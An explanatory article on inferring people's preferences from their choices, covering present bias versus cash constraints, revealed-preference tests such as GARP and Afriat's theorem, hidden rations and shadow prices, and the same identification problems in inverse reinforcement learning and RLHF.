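# Inferring human preferences from choices made under budget constraints and present bias

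## Why a choice does not show what a person wants

Economists, psychologists and builders of AI systems all try to infer what people want from what they choose, a method economists call revealed preference. The method is appealing because choosing means giving something up, while stating a preference usually does not. But people can choose only from what they can afford, and they often give extra weight to whatever happens now. An observer who ignores these influences will misjudge what people want.

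### One choice, three explanations

A woman can have 100 dollars today or 110 dollars in a month. She takes the 100.

She may be impatient at a constant rate. Suppose she gives each month's wellbeing a fixed fraction, δ, of the weight she gives the previous month's. The later 110 is then worth 110 × δ to her today, so she prefers the 100 whenever δ is below about 0.91 (100 divided by 110). At δ = 0.9, for example, the 110 is worth 99 to her today.

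Or she may be present-biased, meaning she applies one extra discount, β, to everything later than now. If β is 0.9 and δ is 1, so that she does not otherwise care when things happen, the 110 again counts as 99 and she again takes the 100.

A person who chooses 100 today over 110 in a month may be perfectly patient but short of cash. She may have a bill for 100 due today, and the only lender available to her may charge 15% a month. If she waits for the 110, she has to borrow 100 to pay the bill and will owe 115 in a month. She is therefore 5 better off taking the 100 now.

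The usual next step is to delay both sums by a month and ask each woman to choose between 100 in one month and 110 in two. The impatient woman values the earlier sum at 90 and the later one at 89.1 (110 × 0.9 × 0.9), so she still takes the earlier one. The present-biased woman applies the same extra discount to both sums because both now lie in the future. She values them at 90 and 99, so she waits. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014) give this reversal in its simplest form, where a person prefers one unit now to two units next period but switches when both are delayed by a period, and treat it as indicative of present bias.

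But the cash-short woman may wait too. If she expects her wages to have caught up with her bills by next month, taking the earlier 100 will not spare her a loan, so she waits for the larger sum. Her two answers then match those of the present-biased woman. If she instead expects another bill and the same lender next month, she takes the earlier sum both times and looks steadily impatient. The test can therefore distinguish present bias from steady impatience but not from a temporary cash shortage, and how it classifies the cash-short woman depends on expectations that the observer never sees.

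### Preferences and budgets

Economists distinguish a person's preference, which is their ranking of options, from their choice, which is the option they take on a given occasion. A utility function represents the ranking by giving preferred options higher numbers. Machine learning researchers call it a reward function. A budget set contains all the options a person can afford at given prices and income. In the standard account, people take the highest-ranked option in their budget set, so a choice always reflects both their preferences and their budget set.

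The impatient woman and the present-biased woman differ in their preferences, while the cash-short woman stands out because of her budget set. The observer has offered all three the same two sums, but what each can afford also depends on the loans she can get and the savings she can draw on. The cash-short woman faces a severe liquidity constraint, which is economists' term for a limit on borrowing or saving that stops a person from moving money freely between dates.

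The arithmetic above assumed that the woman enjoys each dollar when she receives it. But *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) stresses that discounting of any kind applies to when people get utility, not to when they are paid. Suppose the woman could borrow at 1% a month. She could then choose the $110, borrow $108 today, repay $109.08 when the money comes and keep the remaining $0.92. That gives her more than the $100 would, both today and next month, so she should wait for the $110 however impatient or present-biased she is. Without uncertainty, then, a choice between dated sums of money gives information about time preference only when the person cannot borrow or save freely.

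A shortage of money, rather than impatience, could explain the woman's choice. Yet in strict theory, an observer can learn about her patience from that choice only if she faces some such limit. O'Donoghue and Rabin think it very unlikely that most subjects in money experiments face a relevant constraint, yet many of those subjects fail to take the larger sum. O'Donoghue and Rabin call what these subjects are doing instead "an open question".

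### Three ways to discount the future

The standard model compares plans over time by multiplying the utility at each date by a weight and adding up the results. D(x) is the weight on utility x months away, with D(0) = 1. Most of the literature uses one of three forms of D, and each has different implications for the woman with her two sums.

| Discount function | Formula for D(x) | Weight at 1 month | At 2 months | At 12 months | When she prefers the 110 |
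|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | δˣ | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.28 | Never |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1/(1 + kx) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.29 | Once the 100 is more than 5 months away |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.9, δ = 1 | βδˣ for x above 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | As soon as the 100 is no longer immediate |

Under exponential discounting, impatience is steady. The long-run discount factor, δ, is the weight on utility in one period relative to the period before. Because δ is constant, delaying two options by the same amount does not change which one a person prefers. Discounting also compounds, which gives a reason to doubt steady impatience before running any test. A woman with a monthly δ of 0.9 gives her wellbeing a year from now 28% of the weight of today's, and her wellbeing two years from now about 8%. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a man who cares 1% more about today than about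 tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, he would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about a year from now, and nobody does. Even mild short-run impatience, if it concerns utility, is therefore hard to reconcile with a constant discount rate.

Psychologists proposed the hyperbolic form, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses nearly the same sums as the example here. Its agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 after 31 days to $100 after 30. The value of k determines how far both dates must move before the preference flips. With k = 0.2, a shift of one month is too short, and an observer who tried only that shift would mistake a hyperbolic discounter for someone with a constant discount rate.

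The quasi-hyperbolic form departs from a constant discount rate only in the step from the present to the next period. It weights successive periods by 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. A β of 1 gives exponential discounting, and a β below 1 gives present bias. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) plots the curve for β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. The weight drops to 0.59 after one period and then falls by only 1% a period, so after about 25 periods it meets an exponential curve that falls at a steady 3%. Economists adopted this form largely because it is easy to work with. O'Donoghue and Rabin now think it also describes how people think better than the alternatives do, although they concede that little direct evidence compares them.

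With any discounting that is not exponential, a person's plans can change just because time passes. Asked today, the present-biased woman plans to wait for 110 in two months rather than take 100 in one. A month later, the 100 is available immediately and the 110 counts as 99, so she takes the 100, although nothing except the date has changed. If she is naive, she does not foresee this and will go on planning to wait. If she is sophisticated, she foresees it and would rather sign today for a guaranteed 101 in two months than keep an open choice that she knows will end with her taking 100 in one. Many people presumably fall somewhere between. The distinction matters to an observer because two women with the same β can behave quite differently, and the sophisticated one may accept a contract that looks foolish to anyone who does not know she is guarding against her own later choice.

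### What more data would settle

Economists use the term "identification" to describe whether asking more questions could settle what a person wants. A quantity is identified if unlimited data would determine its value, and partially identified if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of possible values. Whether a quantity is identified depends on the kind of data and on the assumptions made about the person.

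Suppose the observer assumes exponential discounting and offers the same two sums a thousand times, and the woman takes the 100 every time. The observer learns only that δ is below 0.91, so δ is partially identified. The observer can identify δ more closely by varying the later sum to find the amount at which she switches to waiting.

Even an observer who can vary the sums and dates freely may be unable to tell a cash shortage from present bias. A patient woman who has a bill to pay and can borrow at 15% is offered 100 now or a larger sum later. She switches to the later payment at 115. If both payments come after her shortage has passed, she accepts anything above 100 to wait. A second woman has no bill and spends money as it arrives, but she is present-biased, with a β of 0.87 (100 divided by 115) and a δ of 1. She gives the same answers to all these questions. Some β matches any borrowing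 rate in this way, so more questions of the same kind will not distinguish the two women, though a bank statement might.

### Where the two lines of work come from

The study of choice under a budget and the study of choice over time developed separately. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis of consumers showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", which he thought was no longer credible as psychology. He proposed to start from purchases instead. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another costs no more reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never reveal the opposite preference. Later economists, including Houthakker, Afriat and Varian, extended the axiom to chains of purchases and to the finite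 records that researchers have.

Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, dates the young Samuelson's support for utility as a pure ranking to about the middle of 1938. He finds it misleading to cast Samuelson, as textbooks sometimes do, as a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility. Whichever account is right, the axiom requires that the observer know what a person could afford and that the person's ranking stay the same between observations. The example of the woman with the 100 dollars casts doubt on both conditions.

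*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) examines the second condition. Strotz showed that if a person chooses the spending plan that seems best today but can reconsider later, the plan is "generally one which will not be obeyed", even if every forecast comes true, unless the person discounts the future at a constant rate. He described spendthrifts who do not notice this conflict. He also described two remedies for people who do notice it. They can bind themselves in advance, or choose only among plans they will actually carry out. The modern distinction between naive and sophisticated people comes from this work.

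Strotz also gave an early example of mistaking poverty for present bias. He wrote that lower-income Americans gorge themselves after payday, overheat their homes when they have money for coal and buy heavily on instalments, and he read this as a failure to cope with the conflict between present and future selves. He reported in a footnote that his sources blamed anxiety caused by low and irregular incomes, but he was not persuaded, since anxiety might as easily produce misers. He did not consider in that passage the terms on which these households could borrow, although a patient family that has no credit and has gone without for a week will also eat well on payday.

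Phelps and Pollak devised the β and δ formula in 1968 to model altruism between generations. Psychologists had meanwhile been fitting hyperbolic curves to the behaviour of animals, and then of people. Laibson combined the two in the 1990s by applying the Phelps and Pollak weights to the conflict between one person's successive selves, and he named the form "quasi-hyperbolic".

### The same problem in machine learning

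AI developers took up the problem of inferring preferences because they found it hard to write down what they wanted a system to pursue. One response is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour by inverting a model of how the agent chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the exact reward function cannot be recovered even in the standard setting, where the agent acts approximately optimally. It also raises the concern that users of recommender systems and personal assistants may still be finding out what they like.

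People make mistakes, so a model of choice has to allow for error. In the most common model, called Boltzmann-rational, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(α × value). At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it picks the best action almost every time. (Many authors call this parameter β, but it is unrelated to the β of present bias.) If α = 0.1 and the woman values the two sums at their face amounts, the model gives her a 27% chance of taking the 100 by mistake. If she takes it five times running, the chance that all five were mistakes is about 1 in 700, and an algorithm that allows for no other explanation will return a reward function in which later money is worth little. Evans and colleagues illustrate this general danger with someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict that person's behaviour very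 well and still be wrong about what the person values.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, observe that systems which adapt to a user increasingly treat the user's behaviour as ground truth about preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of outputs, rests on the same assumption. Biechy, Li and colleagues also describe a case in which a biased user and an unbiased user in a different environment act identically, as the present-biased woman and the cash-short woman do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study this problem for agents that discount the future non-exponentially, as people seem to.

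People can now give an AI agent their past choices as instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write a prompt describing how they like to choose. One copy of a language model received the choices and another received the prompt, and each predicted what the person would pick from 13 new pairs. The copy given the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy given the prompt, and as few as two past choices were as useful as the prompt. The advantage is modest but real, and it suggests that people find it easier to show their tastes by choosing than to describe them.

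In that experiment, though, an answer was correct if it matched the person's own next choice, so predicting a habit that the person regrets would count as correct if the person repeated it. An assistant that learned from the woman's record to take the 100 today would score perfectly whether she was impatient, present-biased or short of cash. If she was short of cash, a loan at 5% would have covered the bill and left her 5 dollars ahead once the 110 arrived.

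## Testing and recovering preferences from purchases at known prices

The woman's choice between 100 dollars today and 110 in a month is hard to interpret because the observer cannot see what else she could afford. Purchases at posted prices are easier to interpret because an observer who knows the prices of some goods and what a shopper bought can work out which other combinations of those goods she could have bought for the same money. With enough such purchases, the observer can test whether any fixed ranking explains them and, if one does, recover part of it.

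### Checking a record for contradictions

Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears by weight. The bundle (1, 2) is 1 kilo of apples and 2 kilos of pears. On each trip, an observer records the prices and the bundle she buys, and treats the amount she spends as her budget.

The next step is to compare bundles by Samuelson's rule. If she buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more, she must like A at least as much as B. If B costs strictly less, she must like A strictly better, because she could have bought B and used the money left over to improve on it. Economists call A "revealed preferred" to B in the first case and "strictly revealed preferred" in the second. Both inferences assume that she would always prefer a little more of something. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain that some such assumption is necessary because a person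 who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything, so no record of purchases could contradict utility maximisation.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of these comparisons that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes at least one strict step.

On Monday apples cost 1 a kilo and pears cost 2. A shopper buys 1 kilo of apples and 2 of pears, written (1, 2), for 5, when (2, 1) would have cost 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys (2, 1) for 5, when (1, 2) would have cost 4. Monday's purchase reveals that she strictly prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1), and Tuesday's reveals the opposite. She fails the test because no fixed ranking explains both purchases.

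With only two goods, every violation of GARP includes a pair of purchases that clash directly, as these do. With three goods, every pair can be consistent while a longer chain is not. Suppose the shopper buys one kilo of a single fruit each day and always spends 2. On Monday she buys apples, when pears cost 1 and plums 3. On Tuesday she buys pears, when plums cost 1 and apples 3. On Wednesday she buys plums, when apples cost 1 and pears 3. She has revealed that she prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. No two days clash, because each day she could not afford one of the other fruits. A program that checks GARP therefore has to follow chains. It makes a table of all the direct comparisons, adds that A ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B above C, and looks for two bundles that each rank above the other, with at least one of the two rankings strict.

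Selling by weight matters because a rational customer can fail the test at a shop that sells only whole items. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a person who buys one unit of a good that costs 3 when another costs 2, and who switches to the other good when the prices swap. She buys the more expensive item both times, which violates GARP, but she may like the two equally and have no use for the change. If she could spend the change on something divisible, even something the observer never sees, she would pick the cheaper item and the violation would disappear.

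### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function of this kind passes GARP, since a strict circle would require some bundle to have more utility than itself. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite record passes, then every purchase in it can be explained by a utility function that is continuous, increasing in every good and concave. Concavity means that a mixture of two bundles never has less utility than the average of their utilities.

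The proof goes through a set of inequalities. Call the prices on trip t pₜ and the bundle she bought xₜ, and write pₜ·x for the cost of any bundle x at those prices. A record satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of trips s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

The number uₜ is the utility of the bundle she bought on trip t, and λₜ is the utility that one more unit of money would have brought her on that trip. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits this interpretation of λₜ to the economist Hal Varian. Another bundle may therefore have more utility than the one she bought, but by at most λₜ times its extra cost. If the other bundle was cheaper, the bracket is negative and that bundle must have less utility. The survey *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes the inequalities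 as fitting the data to first-order conditions, which hold when no small shift in spending would make her better off.

For the shopper who failed, each rejected bundle cost 1 less than the one she bought. Monday's inequality is therefore u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − λ(Monday), and Tuesday's is u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − λ(Tuesday). Adding them gives λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday) ≤ 0, which is impossible because both λs are positive. Adding the inequalities around any circle with a strict step produces the same kind of contradiction, so no solution exists.

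If the record contains no such circle, Dziewulski and colleagues find the numbers by working down from the top of the ranking. They give the bundles that nothing else beats a u of 0 and a λ of 1. They give the next bundle down a u low enough to satisfy the inequalities that involve the bundles above it. At the prices on the trip when she bought it, every bundle above it cost more than she spent, because otherwise her purchase would have shown that she ranked this bundle at least as high, completing a circle. The bracket is therefore positive, and a large enough λ satisfies the remaining inequalities. They repeat these steps down to the bottom of the ranking.

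A second shopper shows the method at work. On Monday, at prices (1, 2), she buys (4, 1) for 6. On Tuesday, at prices (2, 1), she buys (1, 2) for 4. She could have bought Tuesday's bundle on Monday for 5, so she strictly prefers (4, 1). On Tuesday (4, 1) would have cost 9, far more than she spent, so nothing contradicts that preference. Set Monday's u to 0 and its λ to 1. Tuesday's u can then be at most 0 + (5 − 6), so set it to −1. Tuesday's λ has to satisfy 0 ≤ −1 + λ(9 − 4), so anything from 0.2 upwards will do, and 1 is convenient. To get the utility of an arbitrary bundle of a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears, put it on the left of both inequalities and take the lower of the two limits:

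U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 6 and 2a + b − 5.

This function gives (4, 1) a utility of 0 and (1, 2) a utility of −1. Everything she could have bought for 6 on Monday has a + 2b of at most 6, and so a utility of at most 0. Everything she could have bought for 4 on Tuesday has a utility of at most −1. Nothing she could have bought on either day has a higher utility than what she chose, so U explains both purchases.

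The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so the problem is easy for a computer. N purchases give about N² inequalities in 2N unknowns, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which uses Afriat's theorem to do inverse reinforcement learning without assuming a particular formula for the reward.

Afriat's construction always produces a concave function, so getting one is not evidence that the shopper's tastes are concave. She might dislike mixtures and want only apples or only pears. As long as she faces fixed prices per kilo, a concave function will still fit her purchases, and the observer cannot tell from the record whether her tastes are concave.

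### How serious is a failure?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single mistake can make a record fail. Researchers therefore also measure how badly a record fails, most often with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (1973). For a given number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as preferred to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which the record satisfies GARP.

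When the first shopper spent 5, she rejected bundles that cost 4, or 80% as much. At any e above 0.8, both strict comparisons hold and her record fails GARP. At 0.8 they become ties, so her index is 0.8. For longer records, a computer tries a value of e, runs the GARP test, and moves e up or down until it is close to the index.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of waste. A score of 0.8 means that, whatever well-behaved utility function the shopper has, she could have reached the same utility for about 20% less on at least one trip. If she had bought Tuesday's bundle on Monday and Monday's on Tuesday, she would have got the same fruit for 8 instead of 10.

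This interpretation also helps when an observer has supermarket data, which show what a household spends on food but not its total budget. Polisson and Quah argue that the test still makes sense, because a household with other uses for its money should not pay more than it needs to for the satisfaction it gets from food. The argument requires that the household's ranking of food bundles not depend on what else it buys, which the observer usually has to assume.

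One large mistake among many consistent purchases can make the index low, while many small mistakes can leave it high. Two alternatives give more detail. One by Varian scores each purchase separately, and one by Houtman and Maks finds the largest set of mutually consistent purchases. The index also has no natural threshold for a good enough score. Varian suggested 0.95, and in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990) he judged the behaviour of 38 consumers to be very close to optimal.

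### Could the test have failed?

A high score means little if almost any behaviour would have produced one. Suppose prices stay fixed for a year while a household's spending rises every month. Each month's budget contains all the earlier ones, so the budget lines never cross. The household could have afforded January's bundle in June but not June's in January, so its choices cannot contradict each other and it will score 1 whatever it buys.

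Even budget lines that cross may test very little. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real people with imaginary shoppers who pick a random point on each budget line, an idea that goes back to Gary Becker in 1962. The test's power is the share of these random shoppers who fail. The first shopper had 5 to spend at prices (1, 2) and then 5 at prices (2, 1). With these budgets, a random shopper fails only if each day's bundle would also have been affordable on the other day. That is true of one third of each line, so the chance of failing is one in nine. The observer therefore learns a fair amount from the first shopper's failure, but would have learned almost nothing from a pass.

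People don't shop at random, so a test that detects random behaviour may still miss more plausible mistakes. Andreoni and colleagues gave their simulated shoppers choices that real subjects had made, rather than random ones. For a record that passes the test, they also proposed measuring how far the budgets would have to move before it failed.

In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) ask how many purchases an observer needs to detect inconsistent choices. GARP never rejects a utility maximiser, so the only possible error is to pass someone who is inconsistent. They assume that prices and incomes are random draws and that purchases change only gradually with them. They derive a number of purchases sufficient to detect, with high probability, anyone whose behaviour differs from that of every utility maximiser by more than a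 chosen amount. The number rises steeply as that amount shrinks. With four goods, halving the amount multiplies the main term of the general bound by about 128. The bound also depends on how fast purchases can change, which Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to find out.

They also simulated 500 slightly irrational shoppers buying four goods to find the sample size at which a test would reject at least 90% of them. The basic test of utility maximisation, which checks GARP, needed large samples to catch small departures. A test of expected utility, a much more restrictive theory of choice under risk, needed only modest ones. GARP is attractive because it allows any ranking, but this also makes it hard to fail.

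### An experiment with 1,182 people

An experimenter can choose budgets that make the test easy to fail. Choi, Kariv and colleagues did this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 online rounds, the computer drew a random budget line, and the person clicked a spot on it to divide the budget between a blue account and a red one. The slope of the line set the price of points in one account relative to points in the other. The computer then picked one account, with equal odds, and only the points in that account counted. At the end it paid out one round at a quarter of a euro per point.

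The random budget lines crossed often enough to make the test a hard one. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, and every one of them violated GARP. The simulated people had an average efficiency index of 0.659, compared with 0.881 for the real ones. More than half of the real people scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the simulated ones. But only 22.8% of the real people had no violations, and 45.2% scored above the usual standard, Varian's 0.95. In an earlier laboratory version with 50 budget lines, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

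People on low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those on high incomes, and the oldest group scored 5.1 points below the youngest. Among 517 households, Choi and colleagues found that those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding the household's income in earlier years barely changed the estimate. They conclude that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions. This is plausible, and the design supports it in one respect, because everyone faced the same kind of budgets and so a tighter budget at home cannot have restricted the options on the screen. But the correlation cannot show whether people who choose carefully become wealthier or whether wealth makes it easier to choose carefully.

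The experiment also shows that consistent choices can still be bad ones. A person who put everything in the blue account every time would get a perfect consistency score of 1. But because the two accounts were equally likely to pay, that person would often buy the more expensive account and accept a gamble that was worse by any reasonable standard. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice to each person's record, with the accounts swapped. Someone who cared only about the money should treat the two versions alike. Including the mirror images lowered the average score from 0.881 to 0.733.

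### How much of the ranking do purchases reveal?

If a record passes, the observer has a utility function that explains it, but it is only one of many. Utility here is ordinal, meaning only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling or cubing every value of U would give the same ranking.

More importantly, the purchases may not determine the order of the bundles. In the second shopper's case, Tuesday's λ could be any number from 0.2 up. With λ = 1, U gives the bundle (2, 3) a utility of 2, above the 0 it gives (4, 1). With λ = 0.2, (2, 3) gets −0.4 and ranks below (4, 1). Both functions explain both purchases perfectly, so her purchases give no reason to choose between them. Yet an assistant that used the first would offer her (2, 3) in place of (4, 1), and one that used the second would not.

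The observer can, however, tell which comparisons are safe. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) shows that all the utility functions that fit a shopper's record agree that one bundle she bought is at least as good as another exactly when a chain of revealed preferences leads from the first to the second. So the comparisons used to check GARP are also everything the record can establish about those bundles.

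Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to recover information about a consumer's preferences without assuming a formula for utility. For any bundle, the observer can work out from her purchases which others she must like less and which she must like more. The indifference curve through the bundle, which joins all the bundles she likes equally, must run between these two sets.

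For the second shopper, no other bundle that cost 6 or less on Monday is better than (4, 1). The bundle (0, 4) is no better either, although it would have cost 8 on Monday. She could have bought it for 4 on Tuesday but chose (1, 2), which she likes less than (4, 1). If she always likes more fruit, any bundle with at least as much of both fruits and more of one is better than (4, 1). The bundle (2, 3) is in neither group, so the two utility functions could rank it differently against (4, 1).

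More purchases narrow the gap. Suppose both fruits cost 1 and she has 5 to spend. She can afford either (2, 3) or (4, 1), so if she buys one of them, she ranks it at least as high as the other. The observer can also forecast what she will buy at these new prices by checking which purchases would be consistent with her record. Buying more than 4 kilos of apples would contradict Monday's choice, but buying 4 or fewer would not, so the forecast is "at most 4 kilos of apples". This is vague, but it holds for every ranking that could have produced her record, while a more precise forecast from an assumed formula might not hold for all of them.

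### Can enough data recover everything?

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, trace the main result for purchases to Andreu Mas-Colell, who in 1978 gave conditions under which a growing record of purchases recovers a person's preference ranking in the limit. Roughly, a small change in income must not make the person's purchases jump, and the observed budgets must fill out the whole range of possible prices and incomes. Real records cover little of that range. A shopper sees perhaps a few dozen combinations of prices in a year, many of them nearly the same.

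Experiments more often ask people to choose between two options than to spend a budget. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert studied how to recover preferences from such choices in a 2021 paper and again in *Recovering Utility*. They find that a large but finite number of pairwise choices can approximate a person's ranking if the observer knows in advance which direction counts as an improvement. This is easy to know with money, since a gamble that pays more in every circumstance is better. Without such knowledge, a ranking could match every choice the person made and still differ greatly from their preferences on pairs that fall between those tested.

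Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering a ranking, even though each utility function represents only one ranking. Suppose that after k choices an observer already has a person's ranking right, and represents it by a correct utility function divided by k. Each of these functions represents her ranking correctly, but their values shrink towards 0 as k grows, and a function that is 0 everywhere represents indifference between all options. Economists often argue that choices identify a utility function if the theory allows only one for each ranking, apart from its scale. Chambers and colleagues show that such uniqueness is necessary but not sufficient when the data are finite.

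Their positive result concerns gambles for money. For many standard theories of choice under uncertainty, they prove that any experiment that can recover a person's ranking of the gambles can also recover the utility function the theory uses, including the person's beliefs about how likely each outcome is. They extend the analysis to people who make mistakes, provided a person is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, by a margin that never shrinks to zero. Present bias might well break that condition, since it can make a person more likely to choose the option they ranked lower in advance.

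### How many purchases does it take to predict the next one?

Results about the limit do not establish how much data is enough. Computer scientists have looked for numbers by trying to predict future purchases rather than explain past ones. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, point out that prediction is harder. Afriat's method adds a piece to the utility function for each purchase, so the function becomes as complicated as the purchase record and tends to overfit, matching past purchases without capturing any pattern that would apply to new ones.

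The problem extends beyond Afriat's method. In 2006 Beigman and Vohra proved that if a person's utility could be any increasing function, no algorithm can guarantee useful predictions from any finite number of purchases, however much computing power it has. The result concerns guarantees that hold for every pattern of prices. They also showed that a finite number of purchases is enough if purchases cannot jump too sharply as prices change.

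Another approach is to assume a simple form of utility. Suppose a shopper has linear utility, so that every kilo of coffee is worth the same to her, and so is every kilo of tea. She will buy whichever gives her more value for money until she has all she can use of it. If she chooses coffee when it costs 1.5 times as much as tea, a kilo of coffee must be worth at least 1.5 kilos of tea to her. If she switches to tea when coffee costs twice as much, a kilo of coffee must be worth at most 2 kilos of tea. After that, an observer can mispredict her choice only when the price ratio is between 1.5 and 2, and each purchase she makes in that range narrows it further.

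Zadimoghaddam and Roth built an algorithm that does this for every pair of goods. With d goods and wrong predictions allowed on a fraction ε of future trips, it needs about d²/ε purchases, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reduced this to d/ε and proved that no method can do better. For ten goods and a 5% error rate, that cuts the number of purchases from roughly 2,000 to 200.

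They also covered other forms of utility, and the case where an observer can set the prices and watch what the person buys. The table gives the number of purchases needed, again without constants and logarithms. In the last column, the aim is to recover the utility function exactly, so n is the number of binary digits it takes to write each of the function's values.

| Assumed utility | What it means | At random prices | At prices the observer sets |
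|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each unit of a good is always worth the same | d/ε | nd |
| Piecewise linear | The value of further units falls in up to κ steps | κd/ε, if the length of each step is known | nκd |
| Constant elasticity | One number sets how easily goods replace each other | d/ε, if that number is known | A fixed number |
| Leontief | Goods are useful only in fixed proportions | A fixed number | A fixed number |

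Leontief preferences are the easiest to recover because a single purchase can reveal the proportions. Someone who always eats two slices of toast with each egg will buy bread and eggs in that ratio at any price.

These numbers are small enough to be practical, but they depend on two conditions. First, the assumed form must be right, or nearly right. Balcan and colleagues' method can handle a person whose choices fit a linear function most of the time, but not one whose tastes have a different shape altogether. Second, future prices must come from the same distribution as past ones. A model that has learned a household's tastes from ordinary weeks is not guaranteed to predict what the household will buy after a new tax doubles the price of meat, which is often what the observer wants to know. Varian's bounds would still apply, but they might be too wide to be useful.

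### What a pass leaves open

A person who passes GARP has behaved as if she had a fixed ranking, but that ranking may not describe what is good for her, or even what she would want on reflection. Choi and colleagues note that choices will still be consistent if an outside influence affects them all in the same way. A shopper who is always hungry at the market could score 1, and the utility function that Afriat's method builds would describe what she wants when hungry. They also note that people who face a complicated decision may fall back on a simple rule. Their choices will then be consistent but may not reveal their own ranking.

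Everything in this section also depends on the observer knowing the person's true budget set. Suppose the first shopper, who scored 0.8, used a market that sold each customer at most 1 kilo of whichever fruit was cheaper that day. She could not have bought (2, 1) on Monday or (1, 2) on Tuesday. A shopper who likes the two fruits equally and faces that limit would buy exactly what she bought on both days. Her choices would then be consistent, and her score would be low only because the observer didn't know about the limit.

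## When the limits on a choice are hidden from the observer

The market that sold each customer at most 1 kilo of the cheaper fruit made a sensible shopper look confused, because the limit changed with the prices and made her purchases contradict each other. A fixed upper limit creates no such contradiction. If a person never buys a fifth kilo of apples, the record looks the same whether the shop refused to sell it or she didn't want it, and an observer who doesn't know about the limit will attribute its effects to her tastes.

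### A ration mistaken for a taste

Suppose a person gets utility ln x + ln y from x units of one good and y units of another, so she prefers to spend half her money on each. She has 12 to spend and both goods cost 1 per unit, so she would like (6, 6). But the shop allows her at most 4 units of the first good, so she buys those and spends the other 8 on the second, ending up with (4, 8).

An observer who doesn't know about the ration sees her spend a third of her money on x. The utility function ln x + 2 ln y fits this choice exactly, because anyone who has it always spends a third on x. The error appears when her budget changes. If her income rises to 24, the observer predicts (8, 16), which is too much x, because the shop still allows her only 4 units and she takes (4, 20). If her income stays at 12 and the price of x doubles, the observer predicts (2, 8), which is too little x. She takes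 (3, 6), because the ration no longer stops her from spending half her money on x.

A second budget shows that the observer's formula is wrong, but not that a ration is the reason. Another person, who faces no ration, could have the same tastes up to 4 units of x but get no benefit from a fifth. She would buy the same amounts as the rationed person at every combination of prices and income, and both would pass GARP. Even unlimited data on their purchases would not distinguish them, so the rationed person's taste for a fifth unit is not identified.

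Raising the ration to 5 does separate the two people. With an income of 12, the rationed person now takes (5, 7), while the person who has had enough stays at (4, 8). An observer who cannot change the ration can still compare shoppers with different incomes. If a hundred of them all stop at exactly 4 units, a ration is a much better explanation than all of them happening to want exactly 4.

### Shadow prices

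The shadow price of a rationed good is the price at which the person would freely have chosen the quantity the ration forced on her. At (4, 8), her marginal utility is 1/4 for x and 1/8 for y, so she would give up y for x at a rate of 2 to 1. Since y costs 1, the shadow price of x is 2.

At that price her bundle would cost 4 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 16. An unrationed person with her tastes and a budget of 16 would spend 8 on each good and buy (4, 8), the same bundle as the rationed person.

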